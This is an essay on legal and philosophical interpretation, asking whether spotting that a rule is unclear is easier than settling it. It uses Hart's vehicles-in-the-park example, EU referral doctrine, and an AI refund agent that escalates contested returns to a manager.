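# Whether recognizing that a rule is unclear is easier than deciding what it requires

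## Rules that leave a case open, and what spotting or settling it involves

A rule is interpretively indeterminate when its wording lets competent readers disagree about what it requires in a particular case. The problem arises wherever someone other than the rule's author has to apply it, such as a judge with a statute or a clerk with a company policy. In recent years it has also arisen with large language models, which are programs trained on text that can read a policy and act on it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) mentions an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and in 2023 used the chatbot ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue, rather than have staff review each book. Developers also train models on written principles such as "minimize harm", which may cover physical harm alone or emotional harm as well, as *Statutory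 Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out.

In some proposals for such systems, the model decides the cases where the rule is clear and refers the unclear ones to a person. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, recommend something similar for courts, with AI used for simple cases now and for complex adjudication only after long investment in better methods. Someone or something must sort the cases first. If the model does the sorting, the scheme rests on the assumption that it can recognize an unclear case even where nobody would trust it to settle the case. Whether that assumption holds depends partly on evidence and partly on what "unclear", "settle" and "easier" mean.

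### Open texture

The standard example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park, which the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined in a 1958 article. The rule plainly forbids automobiles, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart concluded that general words must have "a core of settled meaning" and, around it, "a penumbra of debatable cases" (passage reproduced in Harvard University's *Legal Theory*). He aimed the example at the American legal realists, who stressed how often legal rules fail to determine outcomes. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart thought many realists had focused so much on difficult appeals that they underestimated how much of everyday law nobody disputes.

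Hart returned to the example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he called this feature of rules their open texture. The term comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who held that language is necessarily open-textured, though Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, warns against reading too much of Waismann's philosophy into Hart's. Hart traced the open texture of rules to two handicaps of human lawmakers, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". A lawmaker who bans vehicles from the park has cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and has decided that quiet is worth excluding them. She has not thought about a child's electric toy car, so there is no earlier decision to consult when one turns up. Whoever applies the rule has to choose between some peace in the park and the pleasure of the children, and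 that choice makes the rule's aim more definite. Canons of interpretation (general maxims for reading legal texts) reduce these doubts but do not remove them, since they too consist of general words. On Hart's account, plain cases are the familiar ones, where people generally agree about whether the word applies, so clarity depends partly on the rule's readers.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied with the example of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, yet Fuller doubted that the ban covers this one, and he held that nobody could tell without asking what the rule is for. Schauer observes that the example works only because a truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech; if the group had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, no question would have come up. He prefers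 another of Fuller's examples, a rule against sleeping in a railway station. The rule is aimed at people who would make the station their home, but a passenger waiting for a late train nods off on a bench. The passenger is asleep in the physiological sense, but a reader who keeps to the letter of the rule and one who looks to its purpose will still disagree about whether he should be in trouble.

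So a case can be open even when every word in the rule is precise. A case may also look clear until a particular fact, here the truck's pedestal, brings out a second reasonable reading (a hidden ambiguity). This matters a great deal to whether anyone can spot hard cases reliably.

### The refund rule

An AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as answer questions, is more likely to have to apply a returns policy than a rule about a park. Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds under the rule "unused items may be returned within 30 days of purchase", and three customers write in about the same model of jacket. The first has never worn hers and the tags are still on, so she can return it. The second wore his for a season, so he can't return it, both because it is used and because more than 30 days have passed. The third wore hers for a single evening, indoors, and wants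 to return it the same week, unmarked.

The third customer and the shop's manager can each defend a reading of "unused" that fits ordinary English. The customer can argue that in a returns policy the word is about condition, because the shop wants goods it can sell as new. The manager can answer that a jacket someone wore to a party is used, and that the word is there to stop people borrowing clothes for free.

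Writers on interpretation distinguish several ways in which words can produce a standoff like this. Capps (2025) defines three in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*. A statement is ambiguous when it can have more than one meaning, as "the bank is nearby" can concern a river or a financial institution. A word is vague when it has borderline cases. Under an ordinance against yellow houses, paint with a dominant wavelength of around 580 nanometers is clearly yellow and paint at 600 is clearly orange, while paint at 590 is neither clearly yellow nor clearly not. A rule has a gap, or silence, when its scope depends on a question that the law leaves unanswered, as when a statute uses a phrase as an explicit term of art but omits the definition. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that the reader of an ambiguous term has to choose among separate meanings, while the reader of a vague one has to decide whether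 a particular case falls inside it. Many terms are both ambiguous and vague. "Unused" can mean "never put to use" or "in new condition", and even in the second sense there is no exact amount of creasing at which a jacket stops being as good as new. The refund rule also has a gap, since it doesn't specify whether the customer gets money or store credit.

For sorting cases these differences matter less than they might seem to, because a single definition can cover them. Call one interpretation of a rule's words a reading, provided that it is definite enough to give a verdict on a case, such as permitted or forbidden. A vague word then has a reading for every place where someone could sensibly draw the line, and a gap has a reading for every sensible way of filling it. A reading is reasonable if a competent, informed and good-faith reader could defend it. Write v(i, c) for the verdict of reading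 i on case c. The case c is contested when there are reasonable readings i and j such that

v(i, c) ≠ v(j, c),

and it is clear when all reasonable readings give the same verdict. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, works through a simple instance with a scooter in the park. A court that counts the scooter as a vehicle for the purpose of the ban fines the driver, and a court that finds no such resemblance does not, although both reason in the same way from rule to outcome.

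With two readings of "unused", the jackets come out as follows.

| The jacket | Verdict if "unused" means never worn | Verdict if "unused" means in new condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unworn, tags on | returnable | returnable | clear |
| Worn for a season | not returnable | not returnable | clear |
| Worn for one evening indoors, no marks | not returnable | returnable | contested |

The two readings always differ in meaning, but they lead to different verdicts only in the last row. Much ambiguity is like this and often makes no difference to the verdict. For example, "purchase" might refer to the day of the order or, for an online customer, the day the goods arrived. If she ordered on 1 March, received the jacket on 4 March and asks to return it on 10 March, she is in time on either reading. If she asks on 2 April, 32 days have passed since the order and 29 since the delivery, so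 her refund depends on which reading applies. An agent that flagged every word with two meanings would flag every request the shop receives, so it needs to detect when the readings lead to different verdicts.

The definition depends on the word "reasonable", which is itself vague. Suppose a customer tries on a jacket for a minute in front of a mirror and then returns it. Strictly, she has worn it, but few people would defend a shop that refused the return on that ground, because trying clothes on is how people decide whether to keep them. That case is presumably clear. If she wore the jacket around the house for an hour, the case would be more doubtful, and nobody can name the minute at which the strict reading becomes defensible. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. In Capps's ordinance, there is a blurred borderline between yellow and not yellow, and an equally blurred one between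 yellow and borderline yellow. Telling clear cases from contested ones therefore has its own hard cases, and anyone who claims that it is the easier task has to allow for them.

Philosophers also dispute whether the law ever fails to determine an outcome. Hart held that judges in the penumbra exercise discretion. Ronald Dworkin held that moral principles help determine what the law is and so supply a right answer. Capps tentatively defends the view that the law directs the judge to an outcome in all or nearly all cases, though on different grounds from Dworkin's. The definition of a contested case is compatible with any of these views, since it requires only reasonable disagreement, and people can reasonably disagree about a question that has a right answer.

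### Recognizing, resolving and acting

Handling an unclear rule can mean any of three acts, which are easy to confuse. Recognition is telling whether a case is clear or contested. Resolution is choosing a verdict and being able to justify it. The third act is acting on the recognition, either by asking a question or by escalation, which means referring the case to a person instead of deciding it.

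The definition of resolution should include justification, because otherwise a coin toss could resolve any case. Capps cites judges whom disciplinary authorities sanctioned for tossing coins to decide close questions.

Someone can perform any one of these acts without the others. A judge may recognize that a statute is unclear and still have to resolve the case because, as Linna and Linna note, a judge cannot answer "non liquet" (it is not clear), even when there is a gap in the law. The shop's agent, unlike the judge, can refer the question to a manager if one is available. An agent can also resolve a case without recognizing that the rule is unclear. It takes "unused" to mean "in new condition" and issues the refund without considering the stricter reading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term ambiguity collapse for cases where a model meets a term with several legitimate meanings and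 produces a single one, bypassing the human deliberation that would ordinarily settle the matter. To the customer, who gets the refund either way, an agent that never detected the second reading looks the same as one that detected it and went ahead. A researcher who records only the refunds therefore cannot tell whether an agent failed to recognize the ambiguity or recognized it and failed to act on it.

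The agent can ask for facts or for an interpretation of the rule. The customer can supply facts, such as how long she wore the item. If she replies that she only tried it on, the case may become clear without further interpretation. If the facts are all known and reasonable readings of the rule still conflict, asking her more questions is of little use, because she will favor the reading that benefits her. The agent then needs to ask someone who can speak for the shop.

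### What "easier" can mean

The claim that it is easier to recognize that a rule is unclear than to decide what it requires can mean that recognition takes less computation. It would then take fewer reasoning steps or, in a language model, less text before the answer.

The claim that spotting an unclear case is easier than settling it can also mean that spotting it takes less information. To settle the case of the evening jacket well, the manager may want to know how the shop treated similar returns last year, whether staff can put the jacket back on sale as new, and what consumer law requires. She may need none of this to see that the case is contested, but she does need some sense of how other people read returns policies, which may be harder to get than last year's records.

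Most people probably take "easier" to mean less prone to error. Recognition is then easier if an agent sorts cases into clear and contested more reliably than it picks the right verdict in the contested ones.

The remaining sense concerns authority. A new shop assistant who says "I'm not sure this counts as unused" doesn't commit the shop to anything, but one who gives the refund sets a small precedent, at least once the next customer hears of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe fixing the meaning of contested, value-laden terms as an exercise of power, which in courts and legislatures belongs to identifiable people who must justify their interpretations and can be held to account. Hart's toy car example supports the same point, since the official who decides whether the rule covers the car also settles, for the first time, how much peace the rule was meant to protect.

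A coin toss takes less computation and less information than any careful attempt to recognize that a rule is unclear, so on those two measures merely choosing is easier than recognizing. The comparison changes only if the choice must be justified. A default rule complicates it further. Lawyers have what Capps calls closure rules, such as the rule of lenity, which requires a court to resolve indeterminacy in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. If the shop adopted a similar rule, "when in doubt, refund", the agent would have both the authority to settle the case of the evening jacket and a ready justification. But it would first have to establish that there was doubt, so recognition would be part of resolution and account for nearly all of its difficulty.

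Unlike the other senses, authority depends little on experimental evidence. An agent that predicted the manager's rulings perfectly might still lack the authority to make them. Errors still matter in an escalation scheme, though, because an agent that should leave a choice to the manager has to detect that there is one.

### The problem of ground truth

Comparing error rates is difficult because counting errors in resolution requires knowing the right verdicts, and a contested case is by definition one on which reasonable readers disagree. Supposing that a right verdict exists does not help. Epistemicists about vagueness, whose position Capps finds plausible, hold that there is a sharp line between yellow and not yellow but that nobody can know exactly where it is. On their view, there is a correct answer for every house, but no one marking a test could be confident of the answer for a house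 near the line.

When a case has no agreed answer, researchers can use a substitute, such as a court's decision or the majority view of a panel. The score then measures agreement with the court or panel, and a model that argues well for the other reasonable reading is marked wrong. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives a test question modeled on an American insurance case. A contractor insured for "landscaping" work installs an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard, the daughter is injured on it, and the family sues him successfully. The model must say whether he is covered, yes or no. Its answer can be compared with what most people think landscaping is, but doesn't show whether the model recognized that the question was open. Researchers can avoid the scoring problem by using only cases with an agreed answer, but this excludes the contested cases and tests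 resolution only where it is easy.

Recognition can at least be checked against a label, "clear" or "contested", which a researcher can get in one of two ways. The first is to show the case to several readers and call it contested if they disagree. This fits both the definition and Hart's remark about plain cases and general agreement. But the researcher has to decide how much disagreement is enough, because if one reader in ten dissents, that reader may hold a reasonable minority view or may have skimmed the page. Readers may also disagree because they imagine different facts, such as whether there was red wine at the party, even though they read the rule the same way. And a case may be contested even if all the readers agree, since the other reading may not have occurred to any of them.

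Alternatively, the test writer can create labeled cases by writing one with a deliberate double meaning and a matching one without it. This takes little work, and the writer knows which ambiguity she planted. The score then measures whether a model finds the kind of ambiguity that test writers think of, which may well be easier to notice than the kind in customers' emails.

Even with perfect labels, raw accuracy on the two tasks would not be comparable. If 5 in 100 requests are contested, an agent that calls every request clear is right about recognition 95 percent of the time but is useless for escalation, because it never flags a contested case. Guessing between two verdicts is right about half the time. Comparing these percentages doesn't show which task is easier, so recognition needs separate counts of misses (contested cases treated as clear) and false alarms (clear cases treated as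 contested).

### Why escalation depends on the answer

Invented figures for the shop illustrate both mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are contested. An agent that catches 40 of these and raises false alarms on 38 of the 950 clear ones sends the manager 78 requests. She spends about half her time on cases that did not need her, and the other 10 contested cases are handled under whichever reading the agent happened to apply. That may be acceptable for jackets. If the agent instead catches only 10 of the 50, with the same number of false alarms, the manager gets 48 requests, most of them clear, and 40 contested cases pass without anyone deciding that they should. A person then rules on only a fifth of the hard cases, although the shop believes a person rules on all of them.

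Which cases the agent misses matters as much as how many it misses. The same flaw can make an agent decide a contested case badly and keep it from noticing that the case is contested. An agent that always takes "unused" to mean "in new condition" might have this problem. It would then tend to miss the cases where its decisions are least reliable. It would escalate cases it might have handled acceptably and decide the ones the shop wanted a manager to see. The shop would do better to have the manager check a random sample of all decisions, or to rewrite the policy to say whether a jacket worn for one evening counts as unused.

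## The argument that spotting a hard case takes less than deciding it

The idea that a machine should separate the questions it can answer from those it should leave to people is more than forty years old. Gardner's *The Design of a Legal Analysis Program* (1983) described software that distinguished questions it had enough information to resolve from questions that "competent lawyers could argue either way". In her Stanford thesis, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, she called this the most important requirement for such a program. She added that legal writers had taken the distinction between hard and clear cases for granted more often than they had explored it.

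Greenspun's *Computer-Aided Law?* describes the program working on a problem in contract law. A buyer telegraphs a seller that he has customers for salt and needs a carload immediately, and asks whether the seller will supply it at $2.40 per hundredweight. The program had to work out whether the telegram was an offer, which the seller could accept to create a contract. Its analysis had eight possible endings. The telegram was an offer in one and not in the other seven, for instance because the terms were too uncertain or the buyer did not seem ready to be bound. The program carried both possibilities forward to the next telegram, and by the end of the correspondence it had nine possible legal situations. It left the choice among them to a judge or jury, and its output was a tree whose branch points were the hard questions they would have to answer.

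Recent designs divide the work in a similar way. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) catalogue ways of combining language models with executable rules. In one pattern, Division by Competence, cases that the rules leave undecided go to a person. In their example, a university's rules admit one applicant and reject another but give no result for a third, who has a degree from Bologna and a score of 7.0 on an English test. A language model assesses the third file, and an admissions officer then receives it with the model's opinion attached as a non-binding note. Handschuh and colleagues insist that the model's confidence must never determine which cases go to the officer. They have not yet measured the pattern's effect in isolation.

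A program of this kind detects only that none of its rules applies. If a shop had encoded "unused" as "no visible wear", the program would immediately refund the jacket worn for one evening, because a rule applies and the program isn't designed to check for other readings.

Other authors also rely on the recognition step. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), a proposal in machine ethics, notes that human rules are often too imprecise to govern every case and recommends connecting simple rules to more demanding reasoning, which requires the system to notice when a simple rule is no longer enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest training models to recognize when a query has several readings and to respond by showing them or asking a question. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists how to handle ambiguous and contested law among its field's open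 questions. No author seems to have fully explained why recognition should be easier, so the argument below is a reconstruction.

1. To show that a case is contested, one rival reasonable reading with a different verdict is enough.
2. Finding that rival does not require weighing it against the first reading.
3. Resolving the case does require weighing them, and often a choice among values that the interpreter may lack the authority to make.
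4. A wrong flag costs a referral, while a wrong decision may do harm, so recognition can be less accurate than resolution and still be useful.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that an interpreter needs less information and less authority to spot a contested case than to settle one. They do not imply that it will make fewer mistakes in spotting cases than in settling them. The argument includes Premise 4 to avoid relying on that claim.

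### The evening jacket as two tasks

Suppose the shop's agent first reads "unused" as "in new condition", which gives the customer her refund. It then looks for a reading that would support a refusal, and thinks of "never worn". If that reading is also reasonable, the agent can refer the case without deciding which reading is correct.

The rule may have further readings. The shop might, for example, accept clothes worn around the house but not clothes worn to a party. A manager does not need to consider this third reading to recognize that the rule is unclear, because the first two already conflict. But it might matter a lot when deciding the case, because it could be the best reading, and a manager who never considered it would then have decided badly.

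| What the agent needs | To spot that the case is contested | To settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | how long she wore the jacket and what condition it is in | the same, and whether staff can sell it as new |
| Readings | two reasonable ones with different verdicts | every reading that might turn out to be the best |
| Comparison | a check that the verdicts differ | reasons for preferring one reading to the others |
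| Background | a sense of what customers and shops mean by "unused" | the purpose of the policy, earlier returns, consumer law |
| Authority | none | the shop's permission to fix what the word means |
| Result | a flag, preferably with both readings attached | a verdict and a justification |

Spotting a hard case takes less work than deciding it, but only when the agent flags the case as hard. To call a case clear, the agent has to claim that the rule has no plausible rival reading, and a single example cannot establish that.

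### How good the rival reading has to be

Someone determined to find a rival reading of a rule nearly always can. Suppose a customer wears a rain jacket every day for three weeks, then tries to return it as unused because it never rained. Her reading of "unused" gives a different verdict from the ordinary one, but it is a bad reading. An agent that accepted any rival reading would flag her return, and almost every other, as a hard case, so it has to reject some readings as too weak. Rejecting them seems to take a little of the weighing that recognizing a hard case was supposed to avoid.

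Courts in the European Union have to deal with this problem as a matter of law. A national court whose rulings cannot be appealed generally has to refer questions about the interpretation of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. It need not do so if the question is irrelevant to the dispute, if the Court has already interpreted the provision, or if the correct interpretation is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. According to the Court's *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), the existence of several possible interpretations does not by itself create such a doubt. A national court may decline to refer if other interpretations are possible but "not sufficiently plausible" (Lexis PSL, 2021).

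A standard of clarity can be so demanding that almost no case meets it. When the Court first set out these exemptions in 1982, its conditions for calling an interpretation obvious were very strict. Advocate General Wahl, one of the Court's advisers, compared the chance of coming across a truly clear case to that of encountering a unicorn (Verfassungsblog, 2021). If judges had applied the conditions literally, they would have had to refer nearly everything that the other exemptions did not cover.

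A defender of premise 1 can reply that an agent can judge a reading reasonable without deciding whether it is the best one, just as a teacher can pass two essays without deciding which is better. An interpretation counts as reasonable for He and colleagues if it relies on the text of the rule, has some legal or practical support, and is free of contradictions. An agent can apply these criteria to one reading at a time. The "never worn" reading meets them. The rain-jacket reading has no practical support, since three weeks of dry weather do not make a worn jacket any easier to sell as new. Gardner's program used a cruder filter, which kept only the alternatives that differed slightly from the analysis on which the telegram was an offer. Greenspun points out that a tree with thousands of endings, most of them absurd, would have been of little use to its reader.

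Researchers can also avoid judging the quality of a rival answer by relying on people who have defended it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) selects hard legal questions by looking for appeals in which at least one judge dissented, assuming that appellate judges are competent and are trying to give the best answer. This applies premise 1, because one dissenter is enough and the researchers never have to decide who was right. But labeling a question as hard takes them little work only because several judges had already decided the case in full.

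Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which spotting a hard case also takes extra work. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy, without weighing one verdict against another. Because the system has to make several decisions to discover that one of them is doubtful, recognition takes more computation here than simply deciding. So Premise 1 holds if each reading can meet the standard of reasonableness by itself, but it does not guarantee that a suitable rival reading is easy to find.

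### If some readings are more reasonable than others

The essay comparison works because an essay either passes or fails. Reasonableness may instead be a matter of degree, in which case the agent has to know how strong the rival reading is, and that strength is partly comparative. Suppose the shop's website, on a page about deliveries, describes its stock as "new, unused and never worn". The customer's lawyer could argue that the page lists "never worn" separately because "unused" means something else, and the shop's lawyer could reply that the three phrases are synonyms. Whichever is right, anything that strengthens one reading of "unused" weakens the other, so an agent that grades the rival is also, to some extent, grading the reading it started with.

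He and colleagues do treat disagreement as a matter of degree. They collect verdicts from a panel of interpreters and compute the Shannon entropy of the split. If a share p of the panel gives one of two verdicts, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the panel is unanimous and 1 when it divides evenly. With five judges, a split of four to one gives 0.72 and a split of three to two gives 0.97.

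Their results suggest why a single dissent may be too low a bar for referring a case. They asked five language models whether real conversations with a chatbot complied with 56 rules, adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, more than half of the conversations had at least one model disagreeing with the others. An agent that referred every case with such a disagreement would refer most of its cases under those rules. Some of the dissents were presumably mistakes rather than reasonable readings, and entropy does not distinguish the two.

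Premise 2 therefore fails if reasonableness comes in degrees. A weaker version, in which recognition needs only rough weighing, still holds. Let s be the share of competent readers who would favor the strict reading of "unused", and suppose the shop wants a referral whenever s is between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent's estimate of s may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. If s is 0.55, the estimate falls between 0.45 and 0.65, so the agent will certainly flag the case but may misjudge which reading has more support. If s is 0.78, the agent can tell which reading has more support but may fail to flag the case. On these assumptions, recognition is easier than resolution where opinion is evenly divided, and harder near the edges of the referral range.

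The argument depends heavily on the assumption that errors are small. If only the lenient reading occurs to the agent, it will put s near zero whatever the true value is, and rough weighing will not help. *AI and Legal Argumentation* (2020) makes the related point that whether a case is hard or clear may not be apparent until someone has assessed it sufficiently. For example, a reader who stops at the word "vehicle" will take the case of Fuller's military truck to be clear. Premise 2 is about comparing readings, which is a separate task from coming up with them.

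### Weighing and the authority to choose

*Closing the Loop* (2026) cites Neil MacCormick's distinction between first-order justification, the syllogism that courts apply in clear cases, and second-order justification, the additional work of settling a case when the syllogism fails. For the jacket with its tags still on, the syllogism is that customers may return unused items within 30 days, this item is unused and the customer bought it last week, so she may return it. Nobody can complete the syllogism for the evening jacket until someone has chosen a meaning for "unused".

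Caputo's *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies Hart's theory to AI systems, says that an interpreter decides a hard case by looking at the social context and the goals behind the rule. If there is evidence that the council banned vehicles from the park to prevent high-speed accidents, bicycles may be forbidden along with cars, but tricycles are allowed.

The goals often conflict, and more evidence about them does not determine how much weight each should have. The manager may care both about treating customers generously and about stopping people from borrowing party clothes. Legislators sometimes leave such choices open on purpose. Linna and Linna explain that legislators write terms such as "reasonable" and "unconscionable" into statutes to delegate discretion to the courts. A program that settles what such a term requires makes a decision that the legislature left to the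 courts, even if a court would have reached the same result.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues say this displaces interpretive authority to the people who design and deploy the model. Greater accuracy would not remove their objection. They argue that if all models agreed on one reading of a contested principle, that might be more troubling than disagreement, because people would take that reading for the only correct one. Avery, in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, likewise classes accuracy and transparency among the "easy" problems of AI in law, meaning those whose solutions people can at least imagine. He considers the hard problem to be whether law produced by an artificial system can have the legitimacy of law made by humans. Some members of the public seem to share the worry. One German participant in the workshops behind *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020)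 gave police powers as an example of a question on which people cannot agree, and saw no point in bringing AI into it.

One counterargument comes from *Interpreting Legal Texts* (2023), which holds that even in a hard case, where the content of the legal texts does not determine a correct outcome, further principles for interpreting incomplete or inconsistent language limit a judge's moral and political discretion. If so, settling the evening jacket question involves less free choice than premise 3 suggests. The interpreter would still have to identify and apply those principles, which nobody needs to do to see that two readings conflict. The objection therefore weakens the claim about authority more than the claim about weighing.

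Precedent makes resolving a case easier as well. Caputo describes how decisions accumulate around a phrase until new cases fit the existing pattern relatively easily. Once the manager has ruled that an evening indoors counts as use, the agent can settle the next such return by looking up her ruling. But it is more accurate to say that her ruling made the next case clear than that it made an unclear case easier to resolve. The EU's exemption for provisions that the Court has already interpreted rests on a similar idea.

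The argument from authority also faces a difficulty, because calling a case clear is itself an exercise of authority. When the agent flags a case, the manager makes the choice. If the agent wrongly treats a contested case as clear, the case never reaches her, and she loses the choice just as she would if the agent had knowingly made it for her. EU law addresses this problem by requiring a court of last instance that declines to refer a question to show which of the three exemptions applies. A shop could likewise require its agent to record why it considered each case clear.

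A referral need not hand over the whole case. Under the same procedure, the Court of Justice answers the question of interpretation and the national court then decides the dispute. Similarly, the shop's agent could ask the manager only whether an evening indoors counts as use, and handle the refund itself.

### What wrong flags and misses cost

Premise 4 allows a detector to make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 10,000 cases (5 percent) are contested and the other 9,500 are clear. Two detectors each catch 80 percent of the contested cases and miss the other 100. One raises false alarms on 10 percent of the clear cases, or 950, and the other on 60 percent, or 5,700.

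| Policy | Contested cases referred | Clear cases referred | Total referred | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Detector with 10% false alarms | 400 | 950 | 1,350 | 100 |
| Detector with 60% false alarms | 400 | 5,700 | 6,100 | 100 |
| Refer everything | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 0 |

Even with the better detector, about 70 percent of the referrals are unnecessary. That detector still does far better than chance, since 1,350 cases picked at random would include only about 68 contested ones. A random 6,100 would include 305, so the detector with 60 percent false alarms finds only about a third more contested cases than random selection would. At five minutes per referral, the manager would spend about 113 hours on the better detector's referrals and 508 hours on the other's.

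An agent can catch every hard case without any skill by referring all cases to someone else. The claim that hard cases are easy to recognize is therefore meaningful only if it covers both the hard cases an agent misses and the clear cases it refers unnecessarily.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a miss does. Suppose each referral costs one unit and prevents the harm from a contested case that the agent would otherwise decide unnoticed, and let h be the average harm in the same units. The detector with 10 percent false alarms then costs 1,350 + 100h, compared with 500h for referring nothing and 10,000 for referring everything. It is the cheapest of these three policies when h is between about 3.4 and 86.5. For the detector with 60 percent false alarms, the range is only about 15 to 39. When h is below a detector's range, the shop would save money by letting the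 agent decide everything, and when h is above it, the manager should see every case.

Premise 4 is therefore true of some detectors and some harms. It is also a claim about whether a detector is useful, which does not show that detection is easy. For example, a smoke alarm can be worth having even if it often goes off when someone makes toast.

Handschuh and colleagues apply similar reasoning to payments. In their pattern, any of several checks can hold a payment, and none can release a payment that another has held. They recommend it where the harms are lopsided, as when holding a payment delays it by a day but releasing a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Their evidence comes from a hackathon entry that they did not rerun. It used 500 synthetic invoices, of which 300 should not have been paid. A language model alone paid 178 of the 300 and code checks alone paid 89, while the combination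 paid none. The combination also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model. On a second set, run blind before the developers added later checks, the combination paid 29 of 600 invoices that it should have held. These invoices had known right answers, so the results show that combining imperfect checks can reduce misses, but not whether any check can detect a contested reading.

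Combining detectors increases the number of false alarms. Suppose the shop used two detectors, each with a 10 percent false alarm rate, and referred every case that either one flagged. If their errors were independent, they would together catch 480 of the 500 contested cases and refer 2,285 cases in total, compared with 1,350 for one detector. Two language models would probably make many of the same mistakes, in which case the second would catch fewer of the cases the first had missed.

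The calculation also assumes that a referral does a fixed, small amount of harm. Handschuh and colleagues advise against using their pattern where the cautious outcome is itself harmful, as when an emergency call is withheld. Caputo mentions an ambulance that has to enter the park to reach someone having a heart attack. If the guard at the gate holds it while he asks the council whether an ambulance is a vehicle, the patient could die, so he would do better to let it in without asking.

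## The objection that spotting requires knowing every reasonable reading

One rival reading is enough to show that the evening jacket is contested. But most of the shop's requests are clear, and a detector is useful only if it lets those through. To pass a request as clear, it has to rule out every reasonable rival reading, and an agent that has found no conflict among five readings of a rule may have missed a sixth that conflicts with them.

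The objection can be set out in four premises, with letters to keep them apart from the numbered premises of the argument it attacks.

A. A useful detector has to pass clear cases as well as flag contested ones.

B. To pass a case on good grounds, an agent has to search all the reasonable readings and find none that changes the verdict.

C. To do that, it has to know where reasonableness ends.

D. An agent that can do all this has most of what it needs to settle contested cases.

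If the objection's premises hold, recognizing that a rule is unclear is not much easier than deciding what it requires. In that case, an organization that doesn't trust its agent to decide hard cases should not trust it to identify which cases are hard either.

When a case is clear, recognizing that it is clear is harder than deciding it. An agent that knows only one reasonable reading of "unused" will decide correctly about the jacket with its tags on, because every other reasonable reading leads to the same verdict. To show that the case is clear, which would also settle it, the agent would have to know about the other readings too.

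Premise A is hard to dispute, since an agent that refers everything has not recognized anything. The disagreement is about the other three.

### A late return that may not be late

Suppose a customer pays on 1 March to pre-order a jacket. It arrives on 10 April, and on 15 April she asks to return it, unworn. The rule allows returns "within 30 days of purchase". The agent counts 45 days from the payment, 15 too many, and refuses. Nothing in the request suggests a difficulty, since the jacket is plainly unused and the arithmetic is right.

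Someone would notice that the rule is unclear only if they thought of "purchase" as delivery. On that reading, she is five days into her 30 days. She could add that the period counted from payment ended on 31 March, ten days before the parcel came, so she could never have returned the jacket in time. The shop could answer that buying something means paying for it, and that a shop would write "delivery" if it meant that. Both readings are reasonable, so the agent has missed a contested case.

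An agent that judged how doubtful a case is by how close it is to the limit would do badly here, because it would be more confident about refusing this customer than about refusing one who was a single day late.

Every online order has the same ambiguity, but it rarely affects whether a return is allowed. If delivery takes d days, the two readings conflict only over returns made more than 30 days and at most 30 + d days after payment. With three-day delivery, that window is three days long, and few customers will write in during it. With a 40-day wait, the readings conflict over every return made within 30 days of receiving the jacket. A shop could test its agent on thousands of ordinary orders, hardly ever see the problem, and then run into it often once it starts taking pre-orders.

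Sometimes a reader can't spot a second reading without knowing a fact about the world, however carefully they think about the words. The classic example is the Court of Exchequer's *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), about a contract for 125 bales of Surat cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships called Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers had meant the October ship and refused the cotton that came on the later one. Their lawyer, as reported in Justia's *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, said that nothing on the face of the contract pointed to a particular ship, but that a "latent ambiguity" appeared once it emerged that there were two. The seller's lawyer had argued that the time of sailing was no part of the contract. In the terms used here, he was claiming that the verdict was the same on both readings and the buyers had to pay. The judges stopped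 the buyers' lawyer before he had finished and gave judgment for his clients without stating their reasons.

In *Ambiguity in Law*, the legal lexicographer Bryan Garner classes this as referential ambiguity, in which the language has a clear meaning but fails to pick out one thing in the world. A cotton broker who knew of both ships might have noticed the problem at once, while a much better lawyer who knew of only one would not have noticed it. The shop's agent differs slightly because it probably had the delivery date in its records but lacked the reading that made the date relevant. Weighing the first reading more carefully would not have helped in either case, which is the best evidence for premise B.

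### Where reasonableness ends

Even an agent that could list every reading anyone might propose would have to exclude the unreasonable ones, such as the reading that a rain jacket is unused until it rains. This raises the problem of higher-order vagueness, because "reasonable" has no sharp boundary and it can be unclear whether a reading is even a borderline case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains why adding categories does not remove the problem. Someone who puts twilight between day and night to avoid a sharp line then needs a line between day and twilight, and any finite number of further categories still leaves a line somewhere. It would be impossible for an agent to find the exact minute of wear at which a jacket stops being a clear case.

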